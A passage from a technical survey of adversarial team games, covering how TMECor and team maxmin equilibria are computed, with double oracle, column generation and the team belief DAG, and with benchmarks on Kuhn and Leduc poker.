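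The last method, iterated linear programming, is a local search that fixes all but one team member's strategy and uses a linear program to find the best strategy for the remaining member. After trying this for each member, it makes the change that raises the team's guarantee most, then repeats. The guarantee never falls, but the search may stop before reaching the maximum. If both members start at 0 in the matching game, neither can raise the guarantee above 0 alone, so the search never leaves its starting point. Starting from even mixtures avoids this.

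Basilico and colleagues tested 100 games of each size, with random payoffs between 0 and 1 and a limit of one hour per game. They found the following for two team members against an adversary, with up to 150 actions each.

| Method | Largest size handled | Quality of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Global optimization | 15 actions exactly, 130 approximately | at least 70% of its own upper bound |
| Short lists, with an error below 1 | 20 actions | below global optimization |
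| Conversion from a joint plan | 150 actions | over 80% of global optimization |
| Iterated linear programming | 150 actions | close to 100% of global optimization |

Larger teams were harder to solve. With four members, the optimizer found the exact answer only when each had five actions, and converting a joint plan sometimes gave little more than 60% of the optimizer's result.

Random games may make all these methods look better than they are, since they seem to become easier as the number of actions grows. Basilico and colleagues suggest that with more actions, the best profile is more likely to use only a few of them. The team also lost little by randomizing separately. In large three-player games a joint plan earned only about 15% more, although in the worst case it can earn 150 times as much at the largest size tested. Games modelled on the "traveller's dilemma", in which players do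 best by slightly undercutting each other, were much harder for the optimizer.

### Growing the game a few actions at a time

These methods need the full payoff table, which may be too large to store. In a fully connected network of 20 nodes, for example, an adversary travelling from one node to another has more than 10¹⁶ routes that repeat no node. For two-player zero-sum games, a standard remedy is to start with a few actions per player, find an equilibrium of this restricted game, add any action that would be a better response to it, and repeat until no such action exists.

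Zhang and An proved that in games with more players, the same procedure always ends at a Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily at the TME. Their example is the matching game with the labels changed and the payoffs scaled up. Suppose every player starts with only the action 0. The adversary adds 1 and switches to it, and the team's payoff falls to 0. Neither team member can then gain by adding 1 alone, so the procedure stops at the equilibrium where the team's payoff is 0.

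Letting the members add actions jointly is not enough either. Suppose the second member also has a third action, which pays the team 1/2 if the first member picks 1 and the adversary picks 0. In the TME of the original game, every player mixes evenly. Against this adversary strategy, the new action earns at most 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, which is the team's current value, so the procedure would not add it. But if the first member always picks 1, and the second picks 1 a third of the time and the new action otherwise, the team earns 1/3 whatever the adversary does. The new action is valuable because it forces the adversary to change strategy, which a test against the adversary's current strategy cannot detect.

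Zhang and An's algorithm therefore looks for joint actions that would give the team more than the current value against some single adversary action. They show that checking only the actions the adversary currently uses is not safe. A faster variant starts from the actions in the best joint plan and uses that plan's guarantee, an upper bound on the TME value, to recognize when it can stop. On large games it was orders of magnitude faster than both their basic algorithm and the best earlier method. Each round still requires solving a nonconvex problem, so the speedup comes from keeping the restricted games small.

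According to Anagnostides and colleagues, the hardness of the TME led researchers to focus on teams that can correlate their actions. Finding an arbitrary Nash equilibrium of a team game is a separate problem with its own complexity.

### Members with different payoffs

The TME assumes that all members want the same thing. A simple way to handle members who do not is to give each of them the average of the members' payoffs, but Zhang (2026) shows in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* that this can produce unstable advice. In Zhang's example, the adversary has one clearly best action, and the two members then play the game of chicken. If both yield, each gets 6. If one dares and the other yields, the one who dares gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both dare, both get 0.

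With averaged payoffs, a member who dares while the other yields gets 4.5 instead of 6, so both yield in the TME. With the real payoffs, a member who dares while the other yields gets 7, so each would rather dare, but if both dare, both get 0.

Zhang proposes a co-opetition equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a joint action and privately tells each member only their own part. In equilibrium, no member can gain by disobeying, and the adversary plays a best response to the team's overall mixture. In the example, the mediator can tell both members to yield with probability 1/2, and otherwise tell one to dare and the other to yield, choosing each member to dare equally often. A member told to yield then expects the other to yield with probability 2/3, so yielding and daring both earn 14/3 on average and the member has no reason to disobey. The members' combined payoff is 10.5, compared with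 at most 28/3 in any Nash equilibrium.

Finding a co-opetition equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two members in a zero-sum game, and finding the best one for the team is NP-hard. But if every member's payoff is a positive multiple of the team's total, the members' interests agree, and linear programming finds the best equilibrium in polynomial time.

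## Teams that agree a plan in advance: reduction to a two-player game, 2017 and 2018

The minimax theorem does not apply when team members randomize separately, because the set of outcomes they can reach is not convex. If they draw a joint plan at random before play and keep it secret from the adversary, they can mix any two plans, and the theorem applies. The resulting solution is called the correlated team maxmin equilibrium, or TMECor. Basilico and colleagues analysed it for matrix games in 2017, and *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) extended the analysis to game trees.

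### The team as one player

A joint plan assigns one pure strategy to each team member. The matrix B has a row for each joint plan, a column for each pure strategy of the adversary, and the team's payoff in each cell. The team's strategy is a probability distribution p over the rows. If the adversary plays a mixed strategy y without seeing which plan the team drew, the team's expected payoff is pᵀBy, so B is an ordinary two-player zero-sum game in which Row is the whole team.

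In a TMECor (p, y), no distribution over joint plans guarantees the team more than p does, and no adversary strategy holds the team to less than y does. These pairs are exactly the Nash equilibria of B. Let v be the value of B. Any p guarantees the team at most v, and any y caps the team's payoff at v or more. A pair (p, y) is an equilibrium exactly when its gap, y's cap minus p's guarantee, is zero. Since the cap is at least v and the guarantee is at most v, the gap is zero exactly when both equal v, which is when (p, y) is a TMECor.

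The team therefore has a single value, and any optimal p forms an equilibrium with any optimal y. Every joint plan that the team uses earns v against y, and no joint plan earns more. No member has a reason to abandon the plan, because changing their own part only turns one joint plan into another. For this reason Farina, Celli and colleagues, in *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games*, prefer the word "coordination" to "correlation", which in game theory usually refers to advice that each player must have a reason to follow.

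Checking that no team member can gain by deviating alone is not enough to recognize a TMECor. Suppose that in the matching game the team draws "both 0" or "both 1" with equal probability, and the adversary always picks 0. No player can gain by switching alone, but the team could double its payoff by always playing "both 0", so this is not an equilibrium of B.

Finding the team's strategy is Row's linear program from the theory of matrix games, with joint plans as the rows:

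maximize v subject to Σ p(a) · B(a, b) ≥ v for every adversary action b, Σ p(a) = 1 and p ≥ 0

The sums run over all joint plans a. The matching game has four joint plans, and only "both 0" and "both 1" can give a nonzero payoff. The constraints are p(both 0) ≥ v and p(both 1) ≥ v. Adding them gives 2v ≤ 1, and playing each of these two plans with probability 1/2 achieves v = 1/2, twice what separate coins guarantee.

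### When the list of joint plans is too long

If k team members and the adversary each have m actions, the payoff table has m^(k+1) entries. The linear program has mᵏ + 1 variables and one payoff constraint for each of the adversary's actions, so it is about as large as the table and can be solved in time polynomial in the table's size. Given the same table, finding the team maxmin equilibrium is NP-hard even with two team members.

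Large games rarely come with a full payoff table. Thirty guards who each choose between two posts have about a billion joint plans, even if a one-line formula gives the payoffs. In a game tree, two team members with 20 information sets each and two actions at each set have about 10¹² joint plans. Celli and Gatti tried writing out the payoff matrix for random three-player trees with at most 64 leaves. Even after merging duplicate plans, each matrix took at least 20 gigabytes of memory, and some took more than 70.

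Only the team's side has to grow this way. The adversary has perfect recall, so Celli and Gatti describe the adversary by the sequence form and keep joint plans for the team. Their linear program has one variable per joint plan but only about one constraint per adversary sequence. A linear program with few constraints always has an optimal solution with few nonzero variables, so some TMECor uses no more joint plans than the adversary has sequences. The solution is short, and the hard part is finding which plans belong in it. (Later algorithms therefore add plans one at a time instead of listing them all.)

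Farina and colleagues showed that, for a team of two, it is enough to list one member's plans. Once the first member's plan is fixed, that member's moves are like moves of chance, and the second member plays an ordinary two-player game with perfect recall. Their new tree starts with the team choosing a plan for the first member. Each choice leads to a copy of the original game, and the adversary cannot tell which copy is in play. The team now has perfect recall, and its strategies in the new tree give the same outcomes as joint plans in the old one. In the example with 20 information sets each, the new tree contains about a million copies of the game. This is far fewer than 10¹², but the number of copies still grows exponentially.

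### Talking during play, before play or not at all

In a game with simultaneous moves, members who draw a plan together have nothing left to tell each other. In a game tree, they may learn things during play, so it matters when they can talk. Celli and Gatti compare three cases.

If team members can talk throughout the game, a mediator can collect what they observe and recommend every move, so the team acts as one player with perfect recall. To build this player's game, Celli and Gatti split the members' information sets. Two positions stay together only if they were in the same information set originally and the team made the same moves on the way to both. Because each action belongs to one information set, the team's past moves also determine what members knew when they made them. The splitting takes one pass through the tree, and the sequence form then gives an optimal strategy in time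 polynomial in the size of the tree, however many members there are.

If members can talk only before play, the team acts as a single player with imperfect recall who draws a complete plan at random. Each member knows what the others plan to do but not what they will see during play. In one of Farina and colleagues' examples, the adversary goes left or right, the first member sees the move and chooses an action, and the second member then chooses without having seen either. The second member's choice has the same probabilities after left as after right, whatever the plan. If the members could communicate privately during play, that choice could depend on the adversary's move.

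Team members who see each other's actions can still signal through them. For example, bridge partners can agree that playing a certain card means strength in a suit. If the members share a secret random draw, they can use it to choose what each signal means, so the adversary sees the signal but cannot interpret it.

Finding a TMECor in a game tree is NP-hard, both when the team has two members with many information sets each and when it has many members with one information set each. The proofs use reductions from logical formulas like those described earlier.

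If team members cannot coordinate their random choices at all, the solution is the team maxmin equilibrium. Carminati and colleagues describe this equilibrium and the TMECor as solutions to the same imperfect-recall game. The TMECor is an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and the team maxmin equilibrium is the team's best behavioral strategy.

All three cases give different payoffs if we add a spy to the matching game. The adversary now moves first. The spy, a third team member, sees the adversary's pick but takes no action that affects the payoff. The other two members must then match that pick without having seen it.

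| When members can coordinate | The team as one player | Complexity for game trees | Team's payoff with a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During play | perfect recall | polynomial | 1 |
| Only before play | imperfect recall, draws whole plans | NP-hard | 1/2 |
| Never at random together | imperfect recall, draws each action separately | NP-hard | 1/4 |

More coordination can never lower the payoff, because the members can always ignore it.

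Celli and Gatti also timed algorithms for the three problems on random three-player game trees, with a limit of one hour per game. With free communication, they solved trees with more than 16,000 leaves. With plans agreed before play, they solved trees with more than 2,000 leaves by adding plans only as needed. These two problems took about equally long on smaller trees, although only the second is NP-hard. Finding the team maxmin equilibrium scaled much worse, and its running time varied widely between games.

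### How much a team loses by randomizing separately

Basilico and colleagues measure the loss by the price of uncorrelation, which is the TMECor value divided by the team maxmin value, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For n players, including the adversary, with m actions each, the ratio is at most m^(n−2). The bound follows from the earlier conversion of a joint plan into separate strategies.

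The matching game with m numbers reaches this bound, since a joint plan guarantees 1/m and k = n − 1 separate members only 1/mᵏ. To prove the second figure, let member i pick number a with probability xᵢ(a). Against an adversary who picks a, the team earns the product of x₁(a), …, xₖ(a), so its guarantee v is at most each of these m products. Multiplying them all together gives

vᵐ ≤ the product of xᵢ(a) over all members i and all numbers a

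Each member's m probabilities add up to 1, so their product is at most (1/m)ᵐ, which is reached when they are all equal. So v ≤ 1/mᵏ, and the ratio is at least m^(k−1) = m^(n−2). With ten team members and two numbers, this bound is 512. But a team that can do its best with a single fixed plan loses nothing.

In game trees, the loss can grow without limit as the tree grows. The two-number matching game with n players has 2ⁿ leaves and a ratio of 2^(n−2), a quarter of the number of leaves. In the spy game, the ratio between talking during play and randomizing separately is half the number of leaves. If the team is a spy and a single other member who must match one of m numbers, talking during play earns 1 and planning beforehand earns 1/m. The tree has m² leaves, so the ratio is the square root of the number of leaves. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) translates Celli and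 Gatti's comparison between talking and separate randomization into the question of how much more a single forgetful player would earn with a perfect memory.

In experiments the losses were usually far smaller. In Basilico and colleagues' random matrix games, the ratio stayed close to 1 even with five players. In Celli and Gatti's random three-player trees with about 2,000 leaves, teams that could talk during play earned on average less than twice as much as teams that could only plan beforehand, whereas the spy example at that size has a ratio of 45. The losses grew with the amount of hidden information in the trees. Random payoffs may understate the losses, because teams in large random games often seem to need only a few actions and so have little to coordinate. In games modelled on price competition between firms, Basilico and colleagues found that correlation seemed to matter more as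 the number of actions grew.

Farina and colleagues compared the two solutions in three-player Kuhn poker, with two players colluding against the one who acts second. With decks of four to seven cards, planning beforehand raised the team's winnings by 41% to 77%. The absolute gain was about 0.01 chips per hand, and with payoffs rescaled to between 0 and 1, the ratio of the two solutions' values is below 1.01. The true gain may be smaller, because the optimizer never proved within its 15-hour limit that its separate strategies were the best possible.

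The worst cases also depend on an adversary who can reduce the team's payoff to zero. Orzech and Rinard (2023), in *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games*, studied travellers whose adversary can only slow them down. Suppose n travellers must cross a city by one of m parallel roads. The team pays 1 for each road it uses, plus a surcharge on the one road where the adversary has set up a checkpoint. Travellers who share a random draw all take the same road. If they choose separately and the surcharge is large, each should pick a road uniformly at random, and their cost is higher by a factor equal to the average number of different roads they use:

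m · (1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ)

With ten roads and ten travellers, the ratio is about 6.5. In a matching game with ten team members and ten numbers, it is a billion. Orzech and Rinard proved that on any road network, the ratio grows at most in proportion to the number of travellers or the size of the network's narrowest bottleneck, whichever is smaller.

### What the reduction assumes

The members need shared randomness that the adversary cannot see, such as a list of random numbers written before the game, with each number used only once. If the adversary learns the draw in the matching game, the adversary can pick the other number every time, and the team gets 0. Separate coins, by contrast, guarantee the team 1/4 even if the adversary knows how the members randomize. A team that cannot keep its draw secret may therefore prefer the team maxmin equilibrium, although it is harder to compute.

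Each member's payoff must also be a positive multiple of the team's total. Otherwise, a member may gain by abandoning the plan, as in the game of chicken described earlier. Zhang shows that the loss from ignoring conflicts of interest within the team can be arbitrarily large, but this measure of loss assumes that all members who want to deviate do so at once.

Even when both assumptions hold, a TMECor is usually not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because players in a Nash equilibrium must randomize independently. In the matching game, no Nash equilibrium gives the team more than half of what the joint plan earns. Solving the two-player game therefore doesn't generally produce a Nash equilibrium among independent players. Anagnostides and colleagues study the problem of finding one.

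## Building strategies one at a time: double oracle and column generation, 2003 to 2022

A team may have too many joint plans to list, but some optimal distribution over them uses no more plans than the adversary has sequences. An algorithm can therefore start with one plan and add others only when they prove useful. In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) developed a method of this kind for two players. In their example, a robot plans a path while an adversary places sensors. The matrix game has a row for every deterministic policy of the robot, but once the cost of being seen in each place is fixed, standard planning algorithms quickly find the best path.

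### The double oracle method

The method, called double oracle, relies on a procedure (an "oracle") that returns a player's best response to any mixed strategy. It keeps a short list of pure strategies for each player and repeats the following steps:

1. Solve the small game in which the players may use only the listed strategies.
2. Find each player's best response, in the full game, to the opponent's strategy from step 1.
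3. Add these best responses to the lists.

Take a 3-by-3 game with these payoffs to Row:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Row 3** | 1 | −1 | 4 |

The method starts with only row 1 and column 1 and finishes in three rounds. The last two columns of the table below give the results of the best responses in the full game.

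| Round | Listed strategies | Equilibrium of the small game | Row's best response earns | Column's best response holds Row to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | row 1; column 1 | row 1, column 1 | 2 | −1 (by column 2) |
| 2 | row 1; columns 1 and 2 | row 1, column 2 | 1 (by row 2) | −1 |
| 3 | rows 1 and 2; columns 1 and 2 | both mix 2/5 and 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The value of the full game always lies between the last two numbers, and their difference is the gap. A program can stop as soon as the gap falls to a chosen ε. In this example it reaches 0 in round 3, so the small game's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. Row 3 and column 3 were never added to the lists, and the method never read the 4 in the corner.

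The method always ends, because every round with a positive gap adds at least one new pure strategy. On the robot's problem, McMahan and colleagues found that their algorithms were at least ten times as fast as solving the linear program directly.

### How many rounds it can take

Double oracle sometimes has to go through a large share of a game's pure strategies, and there can be an enormous number of them. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, prove this with a game in which each player names a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The higher number wins 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one, and equal numbers tie. In the only equilibrium, both players name n − 1. If the highest listed number is 5 for both players, both name 5 in the game restricted to the listed numbers. The best response to 5 is 6, so each round adds only the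 next number to the lists.

With n = 2ᵏ, the players can write their numbers in k binary digits, and about k states are enough to track who is ahead. Double oracle takes about 2ᵏ rounds on average when it starts from random numbers, even though each player has one pure strategy in equilibrium.

This game would be exponentially large if written as a tree. Zhang and Sandholm also found small game trees that force exponentially many rounds, but only if the method starts badly and breaks every tie between equilibria or best responses in the least helpful way. They left open whether a small tree can force this many rounds without a bad start and unhelpful tie-breaking. Two variants, sequence-form double oracle (2014) and extensive-form double oracle (2021), let players recombine parts of the plans on their lists and need only polynomially many rounds in the size of the tree.

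In practice, double oracle usually finds strong strategies within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games with too many positions to enumerate. Computing exact best responses in such games is impractical, so policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, train a neural network to play well against the opponent's current mixture. PSRO also estimates the small game's payoffs by simulating matches. Researchers have used variants of PSRO for StarCraft and Barrage Stratego, a smaller version of Stratego. Because training may miss the best response, a round without improvement no longer proves that the players have reached an equilibrium.

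### Column generation for teams

In a team game, the adversary's strategies have a compact sequence form, so the algorithm only has to build up a list of the team's strategies. This one-sided version is called column generation, because each new joint plan adds a column to a linear program. Celli and Gatti's hybrid algorithm solves the program for the plans listed so far, which also gives the adversary's best strategy against them. It then finds the joint plan that earns the most against that strategy and adds it to the list. The algorithm repeats these steps until the plan it finds is already on the list, at which point the team's distribution over plans is optimal.

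In the matching game, suppose the list starts with "both 0". The adversary's best strategy is to pick 1, and the team's best response to that is "both 1". The team then mixes its two listed plans evenly, and the adversary mixes 0 and 1 evenly. No joint plan earns more than 1/2 against that mix, so the algorithm stops after listing two of the four plans. The members have to choose their response together, because a search that adds actions for one member at a time can get stuck at "both 0", as described earlier.

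The hard part is now finding the team's best response. Once the adversary's strategy is fixed, the adversary's moves work like chance moves, so the team faces the kind of problem that the earlier game with random clauses and variables showed to be NP-hard. The best response is also hard to approximate. Celli and Gatti proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than (7/8)ʰ of the best payoff on trees of depth 3h, which is about 26% at depth 30.

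### The best response as an integer program

An integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each leaf l, let w(l) be the team's payoff times the probability that chance and the adversary make their moves on the path to l. Let rᵢ be the sequence-form weights of member i, and let σᵢ(l) be that member's sequence on the way to l. The team's best response solves

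maximize Σ w(l) · x(l) subject to x(l) ≤ rᵢ(σᵢ(l)) for every member i and leaf l, with every x(l) equal to 0 or 1

where each rᵢ also obeys the flow rules of the sequence form. The variable x(l) can be 1 only if every member plays towards l with certainty. The payoffs must not be negative, because otherwise the program could set x(l) = 0 at a bad leaf that the team's plan does reach. Adding the same constant to every payoff fixes this without changing which plan is best.

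Commercial solvers branch on whether each x(l) is 0 or 1, and prune the search using upper bounds from linear programs in which x(l) may take any value between 0 and 1. The running time depends heavily on the number of binary variables, and this program has one per leaf. Three-player Kuhn poker with 12 card ranks has 17,160 leaves but only 97 sequences per player, so a program that needs binary variables only for one team member's sequences has far fewer of them.

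### Fictitious team play

*Ex ante coordination in team games*, published by Farina, Celli and colleagues in 2018, used such a program in an algorithm called fictitious team play. The algorithm runs fictitious play on the equivalent two-player game described earlier, in which the team begins by choosing a plan for its first member, but it never writes out that game's exponentially large tree. In each round, an integer program finds the team's best response to the adversary's average strategy, consisting of a pure plan for the first member and a strategy for the second. The adversary then plays a best response to the team's average strategy, which is easy to compute. After t rounds, the algorithm has stored at most t plans for the first member.

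An advantage of this method is that it always has a usable strategy. The researchers stopped each integer program after 15 seconds and used the best response found so far. Column generation cannot cut every search short in this way, because it can stop only after a search proves that no better plan exists.

The comparison used three-player Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, a slightly larger poker game with a second betting round after a shared card, and the opponent acted second in both. On Kuhn poker with four ranks, hybrid column generation found the exact answer in 9 seconds, while fictitious team play needed 72 seconds to bring its error within 0.5% of the payoff range. With seven ranks, column generation took 2 hours 50 minutes and fictitious team play took 24 minutes. On Leduc with three ranks, column generation ran out of memory at 40 gigabytes, while fictitious team play brought its error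 within 1% in about an hour and a half.

Those percentages can be large relative to the team's winnings. In Kuhn poker, an error of 0.5% of the payoff range is 0.03 chips per hand, slightly more than the 0.0285 chips per hand that the team's average strategy won with seven ranks.

### Describing a team by pairs of sequences

In *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies*, Farina, Celli and colleagues (2020) used a different description of the team's strategy. Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges had introduced it in 2008 to study correlated equilibria, in which a mediator recommends actions to players with separate interests. For a sequence σ of the first member and a sequence τ of the second, let ξ(σ, τ) be the probability that the joint plan drawn by the team includes all the actions in both. Only pairs that can occur on the same path through the tree are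 needed. The team's expected payoff is linear in these probabilities.

The numbers obey the flow rules for each member while the other's sequence stays fixed. If σ(I) is the first member's sequence leading to information set I, and Ia is the same sequence followed by action a, then

ξ(∅, ∅) = 1

Σ over actions a at I of ξ(Ia, τ) = ξ(σ(I), τ)

and the same holds with the members swapped. There are only polynomially many of these rules. If they described the team's strategies exactly, a single linear program would find a TMECor in polynomial time.

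In general the flow rules allow payoffs that no team can achieve. Suppose chance asks each member a question, 0 or 1, at random, and each answers 0 or 1 without seeing the other's question. The team wins 1 if the answers agree, except that when both questions are 1 the answers must differ. Any joint plan fails on at least one of the four pairs of questions, because if the answers agree on the other three pairs, they also agree when both questions are 1. The team can therefore win at most 3/4 of the time. But the flow rules permit numbers under which each member answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the two answers always win, so the linear program would give a payoff of 1.

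### Games in which the flow rules are enough

In 2020, Gabriele Farina and Tuomas Sandholm showed that the flow rules are exact when a game satisfies a condition called triangle-freeness. Two information sets, one from each team member, are linked if some path through the tree visits both. Triangle-freeness forbids any chain of three links among information sets where each member's sets all follow the same sequence of that member. The question game violates this condition because its four information sets form a closed loop.

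Without such chains, the lines form stars, each with one member's information set at the centre and the other member's information sets around it. The team can turn the numbers into a real joint plan by drawing the central action first, then each outer action with its probability given the central one. The outer actions can be drawn separately because the numbers don't constrain how they relate to each other. Repeating this down the tree gives a distribution over joint plans.

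Farina and colleagues pointed out that a TMECor can therefore be found in polynomial time when the team's information sets meet this condition. The bidding game Goofspiel meets it. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, note that every two-player game whose chance moves are all public does too. Poker does not, because its cards are private. A member with the ace may have a partner with the king or the queen, and a partner with the queen may be paired with a member who has the king instead of the ace, which makes a chain of three.

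### Plans in which one member randomizes

For other games, Farina and colleagues used the fact that the flow rules are exact when one member plays a pure strategy. Every correlated strategy of the team is a mixture of "semi-randomized" plans, in which one member plays a pure strategy and the other may randomize. The integer program for the team's best response therefore consists of the flow rules plus the requirement that one member's own weights, ξ(∅, τ), be 0 or 1. All other variables can be fractions.

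Their algorithm first drops the yes-or-no requirement and solves the resulting linear program. If the solution satisfies the requirement, the algorithm skips the integer program. The linear program was enough every time on Goofspiel, but in only 23 of 227 cases on Leduc with three ranks. The algorithm also starts with plans sampled from a quick run of CFR+, the regret-minimization method used to solve limit hold'em.

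The table gives running times, with a six-hour limit, for games in which two players collude against a third who acts last. The times for fictitious team play are for coming within 10% of the team's optimal payoff, while the two column-generation methods solve the games exactly.

| Game | Leaves | Hybrid column generation | Fictitious team play | Semi-randomized plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 4 ranks | 312 | 27 seconds | 38 minutes | 0.001 seconds |
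| Kuhn, 12 ranks | 17,160 | over 6 hours | over 6 hours | 17 seconds |
| Leduc, 3 ranks | 4,500 | over 6 hours | over 6 hours | 5 minutes |
| Leduc, 4 ranks | 16,908 | over 6 hours | over 6 hours | 1 hour 30 minutes |

A team often needs very few of these plans. In Leduc with three ranks, the general bound is 457 plans, the number of sequences the adversary has. The team's optimal payoff is 0.293 chips per hand. The best single semi-randomized plan guarantees 0.184, two plans guarantee 0.245, and three guarantee 0.282. Colluders could memorize three plans more easily than hundreds, though they would still have to learn a complete strategy for each.

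### Reusing the plans on the list

Letting one member randomize makes the integer program smaller, but it doesn't make the new plan better, because some pure joint plan is always a best response. To make each plan more useful, Zhang and colleagues changed the linear program that combines the plans. For each listed plan, the program can keep either member's strategy and choose a new one for the other. It stays linear because one of the two strategies is always fixed. Each listed plan then represents every plan that shares one member's strategy with it.

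This "two-sided" version cut the time for Kuhn poker with eight ranks from 0.36 to 0.06 seconds, and in some games it was more than ten times as fast. Zhang and colleagues also used it on a simplified bridge endgame in which three players hold three cards each. Programs that analyse such endings often assume that everyone can see all the cards. Under that assumption the value is 0.66 tricks, but the correct value, with hidden cards, is 0.57.

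All of these algorithms may take exponential time in the worst case, since each depends on integer programs. In 2021, liar's dice with four-sided dice could not be solved within six hours. Later methods that track what the team's members jointly know are much faster on many games. But Zhang and colleagues found in their 2023 work on the team belief DAG that such methods ran out of memory on Kuhn poker with 12 ranks, while column generation took less than two seconds.

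## Reducing team game trees to two-player games, from 2022

Column generation works without a full description of the team's strategies. For a player with perfect recall, the sequence form describes the whole set of strategies exactly with linear constraints, but it does not apply to a team, because a team treated as one player usually lacks perfect recall. If linear constraints could describe the team's strategies exactly, every method for two-player games would work for teams, including the CFR variants used in poker programs.

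One way around this is to give the decisions to a coordinator who knows only what every member of the team knows. Because the right move depends on a card that only the member can see, the coordinator gives an instruction for every card the member might hold, such as "call with the ace or the king, fold the queen", and the member follows the part that applies. This set of instructions is called a prescription. With three possible cards and two actions, there are 2³ = 8 prescriptions. If the member calls after receiving the example prescription, the coordinator can rule out the queen. The coordinator has perfect recall because it knows only what all the members know, and no member forgets anything.

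The team carries out the coordinator's strategy without an actual coordinator. Before the game, the members draw one deterministic coordinator strategy at random. Each member can then work out the prescriptions alone, because the coordinator's choices depend only on what all members know. The team therefore follows a joint plan drawn in advance, as a TMECor requires.

Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis introduced this idea in control theory in 2013, for controllers that share a goal but have different information. *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (2021) applied it to competing teams whose members learn each other's private information after a fixed delay. It treats the game as one played by coordinators, whose prescriptions the other teams cannot see.

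### The coordinator in a one-bit game

The signalling game from the start of this report is small enough to convert by hand. In the version that Carminati and colleagues used in 2026, chance picks a bit, 0 or 1. The first team member sees the bit and announces a signal, L or R. The second member and an adversary hear the signal, and each guesses the bit. The team wins if the second member is right and the adversary is wrong.

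If the members randomize separately, they win at most a quarter of the time. Suppose that after some signal the bit is 1 with probability q and the second member guesses 1 with probability r. The team then wins with probability qr if the adversary guesses 0 and (1 − q)(1 − r) if it guesses 1. These are the payoffs from the matching game, and the smaller is at most 1/4. If the members share a secret coin flip, they can agree that L means 0 after heads and 1 after tails. The second member is then always right, and the adversary learns nothing from the signal. The adversary is therefore wrong half the time, so the team wins with probability 1/2.

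We write 0L for the position in which the bit is 0 and the signal is L, and so on. To build the coordinator's decision problem, we link two positions at the same depth if one of the team's information sets contains both, or a descendant of each. The second member cannot tell 0L from 1L, or 0R from 1R, so each of these pairs is linked. The earlier positions 0 and 1 are also linked, because they can lead to 0L and 1L.

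A belief is a set of positions that the links join into one piece, and it represents what the coordinator knows about the state of play. At each belief, the coordinator chooses a prescription, which assigns one action to every information set that overlaps the belief. The prescription leaves a set of positions that could come next. If the links divide this set into separate pieces, the coordinator learns from a public observation which piece contains the true position, and that piece becomes the next belief.

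In the signalling game the coordinator starts from the belief {0, 1} and has four prescriptions:

| Signal if the bit is 0 | Signal if the bit is 1 | Positions left | Possible next beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | L | 0L, 1L | {0L, 1L} |
| R | R | 0R, 1R | {0R, 1R} |
| L | R | 0L, 1R | {0L} or {1R} |
| R | L | 0R, 1L | {0R} or {1L} |

In the first two rows, the signal reveals nothing. In the last two, the coordinator learns the bit from the signal because it knows which prescription the first member followed. Which information is public therefore depends on the team's own strategy. At each of the six beliefs on the right, the coordinator has two prescriptions, "guess 0" and "guess 1". The team makes no decisions after that.

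The position "bit 0, signal L, guess 0" can follow either the belief {0L, 1L} or the belief {0L}. A tree would need two copies of it, and 16 end positions altogether. Zhang and colleagues keep one copy and draw an arrow to it from each belief, which leaves eight end positions. The result is the team belief DAG, a directed acyclic graph in which paths may rejoin but never loop back.

The team's best strategy here gives probability 1/2 to each of the last two rows and always guesses correctly afterwards.

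### Why no strategy is lost or gained

The coordinator can reproduce any joint plan by prescribing the plan's actions at each belief. Conversely, a deterministic coordinator strategy must translate into one action per information set, which would fail if the coordinator could give conflicting instructions for the same information set at two different beliefs.

Each information set gets at most one instruction. The coordinator chooses only one prescription at each belief, so two beliefs that can both occur under the same strategy must have separated at a public observation, where they came from different pieces with no links between them. If an information set later contained positions from both, their earlier positions would have been linked and the observation could not have separated them.

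Both translations lead to the same end positions, so the payoffs agree against any adversary. A probability distribution over joint plans corresponds to a probability distribution over the coordinator's strategies, and an equilibrium between the coordinator and the adversary is a TMECor. The same holds when two teams play each other, with a coordinator for each team. If a team has perfect recall, its DAG reduces to the sequence form once redundant nodes are removed. The construction assumes that all positions in an information set are at the same depth, which means players always know how many moves have taken place.

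The DAG's strategies obey flow rules like those of the sequence form. The total weight on the arrows into a belief equals the total weight of the prescriptions chosen there. A linear program can use these rules directly, and CFR can run with one learner at each belief. In a tree, each copy of a belief would have its own learner, but these learners would all receive the same payoffs and make the same choices, because what happens after a belief does not depend on how play reached it. One learner can therefore replace them all. Zhang and colleagues gave a version of CFR that takes time per round proportional to the number of arrows in the DAG.

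### Two earlier conversions

The DAG combines two constructions that appeared at conferences in 2022. In *A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games*, Carminati, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) wrote the coordinator's game as an ordinary two-player tree and proved that its Nash equilibria correspond to TMECors. A tree makes it easy to apply other poker techniques, such as abstraction. They tried removing every prescription that gives the same action to all hands, and so reveals nothing about a member's hand. In one Leduc game with three ranks, this cut the tree from 1.7 million nodes to 185,000, but the team's value fell from 0.215 to 0.089.

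A tree needs a separate copy of a position for every way of reaching it. Suppose the team plays the signalling game again whenever it ends in "bit 0, signal L, guess 0". Each round has two routes to that position, so after 20 rounds the tree contains 2²⁰ (about a million) copies of it, while the DAG grows only in proportion to the number of rounds.

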